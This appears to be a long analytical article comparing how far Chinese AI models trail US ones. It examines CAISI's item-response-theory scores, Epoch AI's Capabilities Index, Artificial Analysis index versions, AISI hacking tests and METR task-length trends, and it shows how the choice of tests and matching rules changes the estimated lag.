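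A strong common factor gives only limited support for using a single score to compare US and Chinese models. Much of the variation among 156 models is probably between weak and strong ones, which almost any test will separate. The US and Chinese models being compared are roughly similar in strength, so differences between skills matter more. In CAISI's own results, V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but loses badly on hacking. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes multidimensional IRT, which would estimate several abilities for each model instead of one, so that each ability could have its own lag.

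CAISI's version of IRT also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. A version called 2PL instead gives each task its own sharpness a_j, so that the chance of success becomes σ(a_j(θ_i − δ_j)). In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested the equal-sharpness assumption on eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 models and rejected it on all eight. Sharpness varied about tenfold within each benchmark. These benchmarks measure behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, so the result may not carry over to mathematics or programming, but it is a reason not to assume equal sharpness there without checking.

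CAISI chose the simpler version for its "simplicity and strong predictive performance", but gives no figures for the latter. The choice is reasonable with 35 models, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found the richer version unstable even with many more. When they split their models into two halves and used the first to pick the 25 sharpest tasks on one benchmark, those tasks kept only 28 percent of their estimated sharpness in the second. Adding assumptions about plausible values raised this to 68 percent. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) also cites simulations in which small or closely related groups of models made IRT rankings unstable. CAISI's group is small, and many of its models probably come from the same few developers.

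Outsiders could test all of this if they had the table of which model solved which task, but CAISI's evaluations give only averages for each benchmark. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish the full table as a rule. CAISI could publish its table without the text of the secret tasks, and others could still change the weights or fit several abilities per model.

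### An American evaluator

CAISI compares US and Chinese models, but it is part of the US Commerce Department, which has not been neutral about the results. When the first DeepSeek evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI probably has its own political agenda, and ollin would not have been surprised if a Chinese-led evaluation had reached the opposite conclusion.

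The details of the tests show little sign of bias against Chinese models. In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI used a prompt from Zhipu for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. CAISI also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. In July, however, CAISI tested the leading US models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, which favoured them by raising scores where the public versions would refuse to help. CAISI did this to measure the most the models can do, which is more than ordinary customers can get from them.

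Tests run outside the US government also found V4 Pro behind US models. The UK's AISI placed it between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 70 narrow hacking tests, according to Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Those two models came out in August and November 2025, so V4 Pro was roughly five to eight months behind. AISI works closely with CAISI, and Britain is not neutral, but AISI ran its own tests.

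DeepSeek's own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), puts the model "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the best models on standard reasoning benchmarks. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agents, V4 Pro only approached Opus 4.5, which was then about five months old. CAISI writes that DeepSeek's data make V4 Pro look about as capable as US models that were two months old, a smaller gap than DeepSeek itself estimates. The use of different tests could account for most of the difference between CAISI's estimate of eight months and DeepSeek's of three to six.

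Another commenter in the Hacker News thread, ilia-a, objected that the result seemed to leave out two other Chinese models, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6. If either were stronger than DeepSeek's V4 Pro, including it would have shortened the estimated lag. But DeepSeek describes V4 Pro as level with both on public agent benchmarks, so they would probably not have changed the result much.

### A widening gap or a steady one

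The Decoder reads CAISI's chart as showing a growing US lead. It contrasts the chart with the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, on which the gap has stayed fairly steady. In its text, CAISI claims only that the US tends to lead by about eight months, which is weaker than what its chart suggests.

The two charts can also differ because of their scales. On a test scored in percent, rising from 50 to 56 and rising from 90 to 96 are both six-point gains. In Elo-style points, the first is worth about 40 and the second about 170, because the odds of success rise much more in the second case. If an index averages percentages, the leader's gains look small once it has solved most of the tasks, and a gap that is growing in odds can look constant.

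The vertical distance between two lines on either chart is therefore a poor guide to whether China is catching up. The lag in months is easier to compare between indexes, because changing the scale does not change the date when a US model first reached a given level, though using different tests can.

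## The Epoch Capabilities Index and its seven months

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number per model, even when few models have been tested on the same ones, whereas CAISI runs its own fixed set of tests. Using the ECI, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

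### A slope for every benchmark

Ho and colleagues set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Like CAISI's, it comes from item response theory, but it works with average scores on whole benchmarks instead of results on single tasks. It also gives each benchmark b a slope α_b as well as a difficulty D_b, much as the 2PL version does for single tasks. With C_m as the capability of model m, the formula is:

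expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

The slope sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. If all the tasks in a benchmark are about equally hard, models go from failing most of them to solving most of them within a few points of capability, so the slope is steep. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks has a shallower slope.

As an invented example, suppose benchmark A has difficulty 140 and slope 0.1, while benchmark B has difficulty 150 and slope 0.3.

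| Capability | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 73% | 50% |
| 158 | 86% | 92% |

The stronger model's odds of success are about twice the weaker model's on A and 11 times the weaker model's on B. So an eight-point ECI lead does not correspond to a fixed ratio of odds, whereas a given lead on CAISI's scale does.

Many scores are missing because nobody has run every model on every benchmark. The fit uses only the scores that exist.

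The zero point is arbitrary, as on the other scales. On this index, the size of a unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes leaves every predicted score unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to them.

### Thin data and moving scores

A model needs enough benchmark results to get a score. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out on 24 April 2026 but still had no score in the table behind Epoch AI's study of open-weight models, which runs to 28 May. Such delays can make a country's frontier look older than it is. In October 2025, Epoch AI warned that the gap between open and closed models probably looked too large because it could not yet score gpt-oss-120b or MiniMax-M2.

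A score based on few results is also uncertain. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scores 143.8 in Epoch AI's September 2026 table, with a 90 percent interval from 140.5 to 157.8. The US frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so the interval spans about 15 months of US progress.

The scores of unchanged models also differ between tables. Kimi K2 scored 134.8 in October 2025 and 140.4 in December, a rise equivalent to almost five months of progress. This may be partly because the October table scored each setting of a model separately, while the December table gave each model a single score. As with arena ratings, it is safest to take both countries' scores from the same table.

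### What the seven months measure

To calculate the seven-month average, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score on each day and measures how long ago the best US score was last at or below that level. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. It also drops each country's first record model, because the data start in 2023 and those models were probably not at the true frontier. The newest model in the table behind the average is Gemini 3 Flash, from 17 December 2025.

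Taken literally, this rule measures the lag from the release of a clearly better US model. DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025, scored 139.3. OpenAI's o1 had reached 142.3 only 34 days earlier, so the lag would have been about one month, far below the published minimum of four months.

The lag could instead be measured from the release of the newest US record model that the Chinese one has matched, but this fits only the low end of the published range. For DeepSeek-R1, that model was o1-mini, released in September 2024, which gives a lag of 4.3 months. In September 2024, however, China's best model was still DeepSeek-V2, whose match was GPT-4. GPT-4 was then 18 months old, which exceeds the published maximum of 14.

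The published extremes better fit a third measure, how old a record-setting US model was when a Chinese model caught up with it. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after 13.8 months, and a Qwen3 model caught up with the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro after 4.0 months. The only shorter case in the table is DeepSeek-V3, which appears to catch up with o1-mini after 3.5 months, but the table gives the December 2024 and March 2025 versions of DeepSeek-V3 the same score. A later table scores them separately and puts the December version well below o1-mini.

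The average lag, calculated day by day from the December table, is about six months under the first reading and more than eight under the second. Seven months is a reasonable figure between the two, but it could easily be a month too high or too low.

The one-point tolerance can affect the lag measured on a single day far more. When DeepSeek-V2 came out in May 2024, Claude 3 Opus was 1.03 points ahead, just outside the tolerance. If the gap had been 0.04 points smaller, DeepSeek-V2 would have counted as matching Claude 3 Opus, which was ten weeks old, instead of a model that was almost 14 months old.

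### One case: Qwen3 and o3

Alibaba released Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, the Qwen3 model mentioned above, on 25 July 2025. It scored 145.3 in the December table, between Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.0 and OpenAI's o3 at 146.8. o3's 1.5-point lead exceeds the tolerance, so o3 was the first clearly better US model rather than a match.

| Start of the clock | Date | Lag on 25 July 2025 | Lag on 31 December 2025 |
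|---|---|---|---|
| Release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the US record just below | 25 March 2025 | 4.0 months | 9.2 months |
| Release of o3, the US record just above | 16 April 2025 | 3.3 months | 8.5 months |
| Announcement of o3 | 20 December 2024 | 7.1 months | 12.4 months |

The first row matches Epoch AI's minimum of four months, and the second falls below it. The third compares the date of a US announcement with the date of a Chinese release. Comparing them this way assumes that the o3 announced in December 2024 was already as good as the scored version, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

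The lag more than doubled by the end of the year because no Chinese model in the table was clearly better than Qwen3. Qwen3-Max took the Chinese record in September, but by only 0.02 points.

Epoch AI wrote at the time that no Chinese model had yet surpassed o3. The estimated scores have since changed. In the September 2026 table, Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, scores 146.1 and o3 scores 147.1. The gap is slightly under one point before rounding, so by the same tolerance China had matched o3 in November 2025.

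### What overlapping intervals do to the lag

Qwen3 scores 144.8 in the September 2026 table, with a 90 percent interval from 142.7 to 147.6. That interval overlaps those of four successive US record models.

| US record model | Release | Score | 90 percent interval | Qwen3's lag at release if the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 | 7.2 months |
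| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 | 3.8 months |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 | 3.3 months |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | 146.0 to 151.3 | 1.5 months |

These lags are not equally likely, because two models can differ in capability even if their intervals overlap. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, there is about a 10 percent chance that Qwen3 is really better than o3, and a similar chance that it is better than o3-pro.

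That would be enough to count as caught up under the rule Epoch AI uses for open-weight models. Epoch AI resamples the benchmark scores many times and refits the index to each sample. If the later model beats an earlier record in at least 5 percent of the refits, Epoch AI treats it as having plausibly caught up. By this rule, Qwen3 would probably have had no lag when it came out, because o3-pro was then the US record holder. The lag would have been counted from 7 August, when OpenAI released GPT-5, and would have reached 4.8 months by the end of the year.

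Comparing two models within each refit is better than checking whether their intervals overlap, because some errors affect both models. In the table from May 2026, the intervals for most leading models reach six to eight points above their scores, probably because the scores at the top of the scale move up or down together between refits. Such a shift widens each model's interval but is little evidence of which model is better.

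The 5 percent threshold still favors the model that is behind, because that model counts as caught up unless the data can rule it out. Sparse data often can't, so a Chinese model with few benchmark results could look closer to the frontier simply because its score is uncertain.

### The lag in 2026

Epoch AI's September 2026 table includes models released up to 13 August, so it allows a more recent estimate than the seven-month figure. This table lists every Chinese record of the year, with the first US model to score at least as high.

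| Chinese record | Release in 2026 | Score | First US model at that level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 5.7 months |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 March | 149.4 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 7.8 months |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 4.6 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 months |
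| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 5.2 months |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 months |

The daily lag averaged 6.4 months from 1 January to 13 August 2026, peaking at 9.4 months just before Kimi K2.5 came out. With the one-point tolerance, the average is 6.0 months counting from the first clearly better US model and 7.4 months counting from the newest US model matched. The comparable averages for 2023 to 2025 were about six months and more than eight, so the lag in 2026 was similar or slightly shorter.

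The index also agrees well with CAISI's estimate. It gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 149.2 points, just below the 150 for GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. The two methods probably share some benchmarks, so the agreement is not fully independent.

But Kimi K2.6, another Chinese model, came out four days before V4 Pro and scored almost two points higher on this index, enough to pass GPT-5. Counting K2.6 would have put China about five months behind on the day DeepSeek released V4 Pro. The two models' intervals overlap, so their order is uncertain, but leaving out K2.6 may have added about three months to CAISI's figure.

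The ECI gives some support to CAISI's later finding that GLM-5.2 is closer to the frontier than V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 scores 2.8 points higher than V4 Pro on the index, which is equivalent to more than two months of US progress.

### Why eight points can be four months

Epoch AI has also measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, both in months and in points.

| Period | Lag | Gap in points | The same gap at 14 points a year |
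|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (1.1 to 5.3) | 7 (0 to 14) | 6.0 months |
| January to May 2026 | 4 months | 8 (7 to 11) | 6.9 months |

The figures in brackets are 90 percent intervals. The headline of the first study, by Epoch AI, gives its lag as three months.

Dividing the gap in points by the speed of progress gives a much longer lag than Epoch AI gets by matching models. For the first period, the difference is probably even larger than the table shows, because models without reasoning advanced by only 6 points a year until early 2025. At that speed, seven points would take 14 months.

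For 2026, most of the difference comes from the 5 percent rule. If an open model must instead score strictly higher than the closed model it is catching up to, Epoch AI puts the average lag at six months. That is close to the 6.9 months that division gives, and equal to the result for a gap of seven points, the low end of the interval.

Kimi K2.6 shows how the rule removes those months. On 23 April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, K2.6 was the best open model and trailed by 7.8 points in the May table. Dividing that gap by the rate of progress gives a lag of 6.6 months. Counting from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the first US model to score above K2.6, gives 5.1 months. If K2.6 counts as level with Gemini 3 Pro, which was less than two points ahead, the count starts from the release of GPT-5.2 Pro and the lag falls to 4.4 months. If K2.6 also counts as level with GPT-5.2 Pro, the lag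 is 2.5 months.

Even without a tolerance, matching tends to give a slightly shorter lag than converting the point gap to months, because the US frontier rises in steps. The average gap between the US and China from January to mid-August 2026 was 8.4 points, which converts to 7.2 months, while matching gave 6.4 months. Matching counts from the release of the first US model to reach the Chinese level. That model was on average 1.5 points above the Chinese level, and matching leaves out those extra points, which are equal to more than a month of US progress.

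Dividing the score gap by the usual rate of progress can also give a shorter lag than counting the months since a US model passed the same score. On 13 August 2026, Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind Claude Fable 5, or 4.4 months at 14 points a year. But GPT-5.4 Pro had passed K3's score 5.3 months earlier. The US frontier had gained less than one point since April, so 14 points a year was too high a rate for that period.

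Matching without the 5 percent rule is still the better way to measure a backward lag. Matching with the rule is more lenient and instead identifies the most recent US model that the Chinese or open model might plausibly equal.

The gap in points is still worth reporting, because a lag in months can shrink when the US speeds up. In the winter of 2023–24, China's best model, Yi-34B, trailed GPT-4 by about nine points, and GPT-4 was almost 14 months old before a Chinese model caught up with it. In 2026 the average gap was 8.4 points, but the average lag was about six months. If a point means the same at both ends of the scale, as the index assumes, Chinese developers had barely narrowed the gap in capability. The lag fell mainly because the US frontier was moving more than twice as fast as before.

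## How the choice of tests changes the lag

The day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, scaling01 used the same matching method to estimate the model's lag behind the US frontier on two indexes. The lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026) and 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary version of the ECI. Only the index changed, so the difference between the estimates has to come from the tests and the way each index combines them.

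### Kimi K3 on two indexes

K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index. Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, scored 56, and Claude Fable 5, released 37 days earlier, scored 60. Those gaps give the lags of 1.6 and 1.2 months. On the ECI, the models with scores closest to K3's were the much older GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. The two indexes differ about as much when the lag is estimated from trend lines, which give 2.9 months on the Intelligence Index and 6.1 months on the ECI. If both countries' trend lines continue, China overtakes the US in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but never on the ECI.

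Artificial Analysis chooses the weights for the Intelligence Index, and in July it gave agent tasks and coding 58 percent of the total. scaling01 objects to hand-picked weights, which the ECI relies on less, and regards the Intelligence Index as a measure of everyday usefulness, not general ability. But the ECI isn't neutral either, because its scores depend on which tests someone has run. K3's preliminary score came from about nine tests, including competition mathematics, science questions, agent tasks and chess puzzles. The chess puzzles have little relevance for a company choosing a model for office work.

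The two indexes may also differ in which versions of the US models they cover. GPT-5.4 Pro, the first US model above K3 on the ECI, is a more expensive version of GPT-5.4. On the Intelligence Index, no US model before Fable 5 scored higher than K3, so GPT-5.4 Pro either scored no higher than K3 or had no score. Leaving out the most expensive US versions tends to make the estimated lag too short, because the first US model to match K3 may be missing and the lag is then measured from a later one.

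The choice of tests also changes the lag for models other than K3. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* plots the lag of open-weight models on the ECI, in response to a similar graph based on the Intelligence Index. The two graphs diverge, and the lag on the Intelligence Index falls sharply at the end.

### When the index changes its tests

Artificial Analysis replaced many of the index's tests during 2026 and rescored existing models. Comparing two models' scores before and after each revision shows how changing the tests affects the gap between them.

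| Models | Earlier version | Later version | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 | 60 and 54 (4.0) | 55 and 43 (4.1) | 6 to 12 points |
| GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60 and 52 (4.0) | 55 and 44 (4.1) | 8 to 11 points |
| Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 | 60 and 57 (4.1) | 50 and 44 (4.3) | 3 to 6 points |

The gap grew in all three cases. The June revision, version 4.1, also reversed the order of two Chinese models. Artificial Analysis had Kimi K2.6 two points ahead of V4 Pro in version 4.0 but one point behind in version 4.1. Someone measuring the Chinese frontier would have picked a different model after the change.

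The gap jumped most when the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index moved to version 5 on 27 October 2026. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, the strongest open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points on version 4.3 and by 12 on version 5, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58. K3.1 Pro was probably also the model that trailed by 3 points, because the best open-weight models of early September trailed by 9 on version 4.3. Moonshot had not yet published K3.1 Pro's weights, so its place among open-weight models was provisional. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place a day after the announcement, so the gap to the leader is now at least 12 points.

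Version 5 was the first version of the index to consist mostly of tests with private questions or answers. Their share was 20 percent in version 4.1. Artificial Analysis raised it to 40 percent in version 4.2, partly "to prevent gaming", then to 45 percent in version 4.3 and 60 percent in version 5. IT之家 concludes that the new version removed the part of the scores that came from optimising for public questions.

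The individual tests don't support that explanation very well. IT之家 found K3.1 Pro's weakest results on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which both belong to the public 40 percent of version 5. According to the test weights Artificial Analysis lists, the private 60 percent consists of AA-Briefcase (office projects), FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software), AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge), CritPt (physics) and AutomationBench-AA (business workflows).

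HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, half on knowledge and half on reasoning. K3.1 Pro scored 37 percent and Opus 5.5 scored 68. The test has a weight of a tenth, so this 31-point difference accounts for 3.1 points of Opus 5.5's 12-point lead. On Terminal-Bench-Science, where models solve scientific problems at a computer's command line, K3.1 Pro scored 34 percent and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 63. Opus 5.5 scored no higher than Astra, so this test accounts for at most 4.4 points of its lead. Together, the two public tests could account for as much as 7.5 of the 12 points.

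However, both tests were new to the index, so developers had had less time to train for them than for the tests they replaced. Version 5 changed 40 percent of the index by weight, but a newly added private test, FrontierCode 2.0, made up only 15 percent of the index. The wider gap shows that Chinese models did worse on newer, harder tests, but not that they did worse because tests were private.

The gap in points also can't be converted directly into months. K3's gap to Fable 5 doubled between versions 4.1 and 4.3, but its backward lag at release did not necessarily double. If Opus 4.8 had moved above K3 on the newer tests, the lag would have grown from 37 days to 49. If GPT-5.5, which was two points behind K3 on version 4.1, had also overtaken it, the lag would have been almost three months. Calculating K3.1 Pro's lag on version 5 requires the scores of older US models on that version and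 the date when one of them first reached 46.

Mixing scores from different versions makes this worse. Fable 5's score fell from 60 to 50 between versions, although the model had not become weaker. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, warns that differences between versions may reflect the tests as well as the models. To solve this problem, Artificial Analysis introduced a Progress Index alongside version 5. It places the main language models since November 2022 on one scale, using a method modelled on the ECI, so it is the better of the two indexes for estimating a lag.

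### Three percent or 45 percent

In early October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea reported that the best Chinese models trailed their US rivals by 3 percent, down from about 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. The figure is based on scores from LiveBench, a collection of questions, puzzles and tasks, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 81.1 points and Anthropic's best model had 83.4 (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026).

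Three weeks later, V4.1 Flash scored 32 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, against 58 for Opus 5.5. The gap, again as a share of the leader's score, was 45 percent. V4.1 Flash also trailed Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which scored 36.

Part of the difference comes from the scale, because percentages make gaps near the top look small. The two results are somewhat closer when expressed as odds of success. The leader's odds are about 1.2 times those of V4.1 Flash on LiveBench and about 2.9 times on version 5, though the second ratio is rough because the index also includes converted ratings and penalties. The gap is still much larger on version 5, so the two sets of tests must measure different abilities.

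A difference between versions of V4.1 Flash is an unlikely explanation. The version tested on FrontierCode seems to be newer than the one in Lea's report, since IT之家 labels it "1017", apparently for 17 October. A newer version would more likely have done better.

Both comparisons are poor estimates of the gap between the two countries. V4.1 Flash was the highest-ranked Chinese model on LiveBench, but K3.1 Pro scored 14 points higher on version 5, so the Chinese frontier trailed by 12 points there, not 26. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese, and Lea cautioned that such rankings shift. The fall from 15 to 3 percent also can't be converted into a fall in months without the dates of the US models that V4.1 Flash had matched.

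### Tests the developer chooses

Developers choose which results to publish when they announce a model. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind US models, but noted that DeepSeek's own results made the model look level with US models that were only two months old.

Chinese models had similarly short lags on tests chosen by an outside company. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated lags on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, counting from the first closed model to reach the same score. V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind when it came out, and GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind. DeepSeek hiding its bad results therefore can't be the whole explanation. The short lag is typical of the mostly public tests in common use at the time, whoever ran them.

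Moonshot published 35 test results for Kimi K3. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. If the model that wins most tests is the better one, K3 was ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was then a week old, and behind Fable 5, which was 37 days old. That is a lag of 1.2 months, the same as the shortest estimate from the Intelligence Index.

Of Moonshot's 35 tests, 12 covered images, 12 agent tasks, 8 coding, and 3 knowledge and reasoning. scaling01 points out that none covered hacking, biology, long documents or serious mathematics. A count of wins gives each test equal weight, so adding ten more image tests could change which US model K3 seems to match.

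### Hacking

The UK's AISI has published the most detailed lag estimates for a single field, cybersecurity. Its 70 narrow hacking tasks cover finding flaws in software, reverse-engineering programs, attacking websites and breaking codes. The tasks have four levels of difficulty, from tasks for people without technical training to tasks for experts, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model carries out a longer attack.

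Import AI reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on the narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out 4.3 months earlier. On the ranges, AISI found it closer to Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, which makes the lag about seven months. AISI's "4 to 7 months" therefore combines a shorter lag on short tasks with a longer one on long tasks, rather than giving a margin of error around one result.

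AISI estimated a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, which suggests that open-weight models caught up by about two or three months at hacking. This comparison is uncertain because the earlier range comes from internal evaluations of other models. The joint AISI and CAISI test of Kimi K3 did not estimate a lag in months, but K3 did poorly at hacking even though it ranked near the top of the Intelligence Index that month.

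### Mathematics and coding

K3's longest lag was in mathematics, at over seven months, because it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro on Epoch AI's FrontierMath. But DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on CAISI's mathematics tests, which have easier problems. When most leading models solve over 90 percent of a test, their scores can't show which model is ahead on harder problems.

Chinese models have come much closer to US models in coding. Kimi K3 led Arena's web-development ranking in July. scaling01 also judged that it shared the frontier with Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests how well models write fast low-level programs for AI chips. When the testing company vals.ai ran every model with the same software on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, GLM-5.2 almost tied with Claude Opus 4.7 and trailed Opus 4.8 by roughly four points.

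The coding results in version 5 of the Intelligence Index are mixed. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67 percent, so China had no lag on that test. On FrontierCode 2.0, which grades whether a project's maintainers would accept a change, V4.1 Flash scored 28 percent, slightly ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7 percent but behind Opus 5.5.

Neither of the close results shows which model is better. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, so a score of 67 percent could be off by up to 11 points either way because of which tasks happened to be chosen. For V4.1 Flash on FrontierCode's 132 tasks, the margin is up to 8 points. But a margin of 11 points is too small to explain why K3.1 Pro got about half of Astra's score on Terminal-Bench-Science.

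### Long tasks

METR, a research nonprofit, measures the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. In September 2026, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, fitted trends to METR's data and put open-weight models 4.4 months behind closed ones. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* that, according to the fit, closed models could by then handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours.

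Mozilla also estimates that the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. At the closed models' pace, a 4.4-month lag means open models can handle tasks about 57 percent as long as closed models can, or roughly five to seven hours.

If both rates continued, the lag would shrink by about 0.4 months every month and disappear by the summer of 2027. Neither the ECI nor AISI's hacking tests show the gap closing nearly that fast, which is a reason to doubt the rates. Small errors in two fitted growth rates can also cause a large error in the difference between them. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. However, Epoch AI's estimate for open-weight models on the ECI was also four months.

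The 4.4-month estimate assumes that customers access the models over the internet through a company that can run the largest ones. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration needs 64 or more AI chips. The best open model that fits on a single server was 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on one chip was 23 points below. A company that must keep the model on its own machine therefore faces a longer lag.

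### The lags side by side

The table compares these results. "First US model" means the first to reach the Chinese model's level, and "neighbours" means the US models just above and below it. The lag is as of the Chinese model's release date, except in rows that give a fitted trend.

| Date | Model | Test | Rule | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's chosen tests | Similar US models, as CAISI reads them | about 2 |
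| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Intelligence Index 4.1 | First closed model | 2.2 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI's narrow hacking tasks | Neighbours | 5 to 8 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's suite | Similar US model | 8 |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Intelligence Index 4.1 | First closed model | 3.4 |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | AISI's narrow hacking tasks | Closest US model | 4.3 |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | AISI's cyber ranges | Closest US model | about 7 |
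| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Intelligence Index 4.1 | Neighbours | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Preliminary ECI | Neighbours | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | FrontierMath | Still below a US model of December 2025 | over 7 |
| September 2026 | Open-weight models | METR task lengths | Mozilla's fitted trends | 4.4 |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | First US model | none |

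On version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, the lags of three Chinese models from three companies differ by about two months. Changing the test changes the lag of any one of those models by three to six months. A claim that China gained two months between spring and summer is therefore unreliable unless both estimates use the same tests.

The rules for choosing which US model to compare against also differ, but they explain less of the spread. For Kimi K3, using the US model just below it instead of the one just above changes the lag by 12 days on the Intelligence Index and about four weeks on the ECI. Switching indexes changes the lag by at least 2.8 months.

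### How a lag in one field becomes a lag in AI

News reports often omit the name of the test. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions in its first sentence, but not in its headline, that AISI's result concerns hacking. In NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, a technology executive says of open-source AI in general that "what took 10 months now takes four". AISI's range went from 6 to 10 months to 4 to 7 months, so he compared the top of the first range with the bottom of the second. The midpoint fell from 8 months to 5.5.

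Mozilla's estimate concerns the length of tasks that open-weight models can complete. The Tom's Hardware headline turned this into a claim that China's models are four months behind US ones, which replaces "open-weight" with "Chinese" and leaves out task length. The article explains what Mozilla measured, but most people who repeat the number will have seen only the headline.

IT之家 chose the opposite emphasis for version 5. It reports in its headline that V4.1 Flash has the highest FrontierCode score of any open model, and only later in the article that the model is 26 points behind on the whole index.

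### Contamination and training for the test

The usual explanation for short lags on public tests is contamination. If a test's questions and answers are online, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then reproduce memorized answers instead of working them out. DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* mentions contamination as one possible reason leading models had largely mastered the three tests that Artificial Analysis dropped in January 2026.

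A developer can also train a model for a test without seeing its questions, by having it practise on many similar tasks. The model gains a real skill, though perhaps a narrow one. scaling01 suggests that the abilities covered by the Intelligence Index are easy to target because they are visible and suit reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks with checkable results.

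Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment provides the best evidence that this affects Chinese models more. He found Chinese models four to six months behind US ones on public tests, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* adds that GLM-5.2, which came out after his analysis, showed the same pattern on its first two private tests. Ihle thinks Chinese laboratories "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to.

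The four extra months fit CAISI's estimate, but they may not all come from training for tests. Private tests may cover different skills from public ones, or harder problems, as FrontierMath does compared with school competitions. Small samples could matter too. *How far behind are open models?* measures lags by comparing the dates when a closed and an open model first reached a given score on a test. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached one such score 4.3 months before DeepSeek-R1. The post warns of a "winner's-curse bias", because the first model to pass a given score has often been a little lucky. If a test includes more closed models than open ones, the closed models have more chances to be lucky, which makes the measured lag too long. This would explain some of Ihle's result if private tests include fewer Chinese models.

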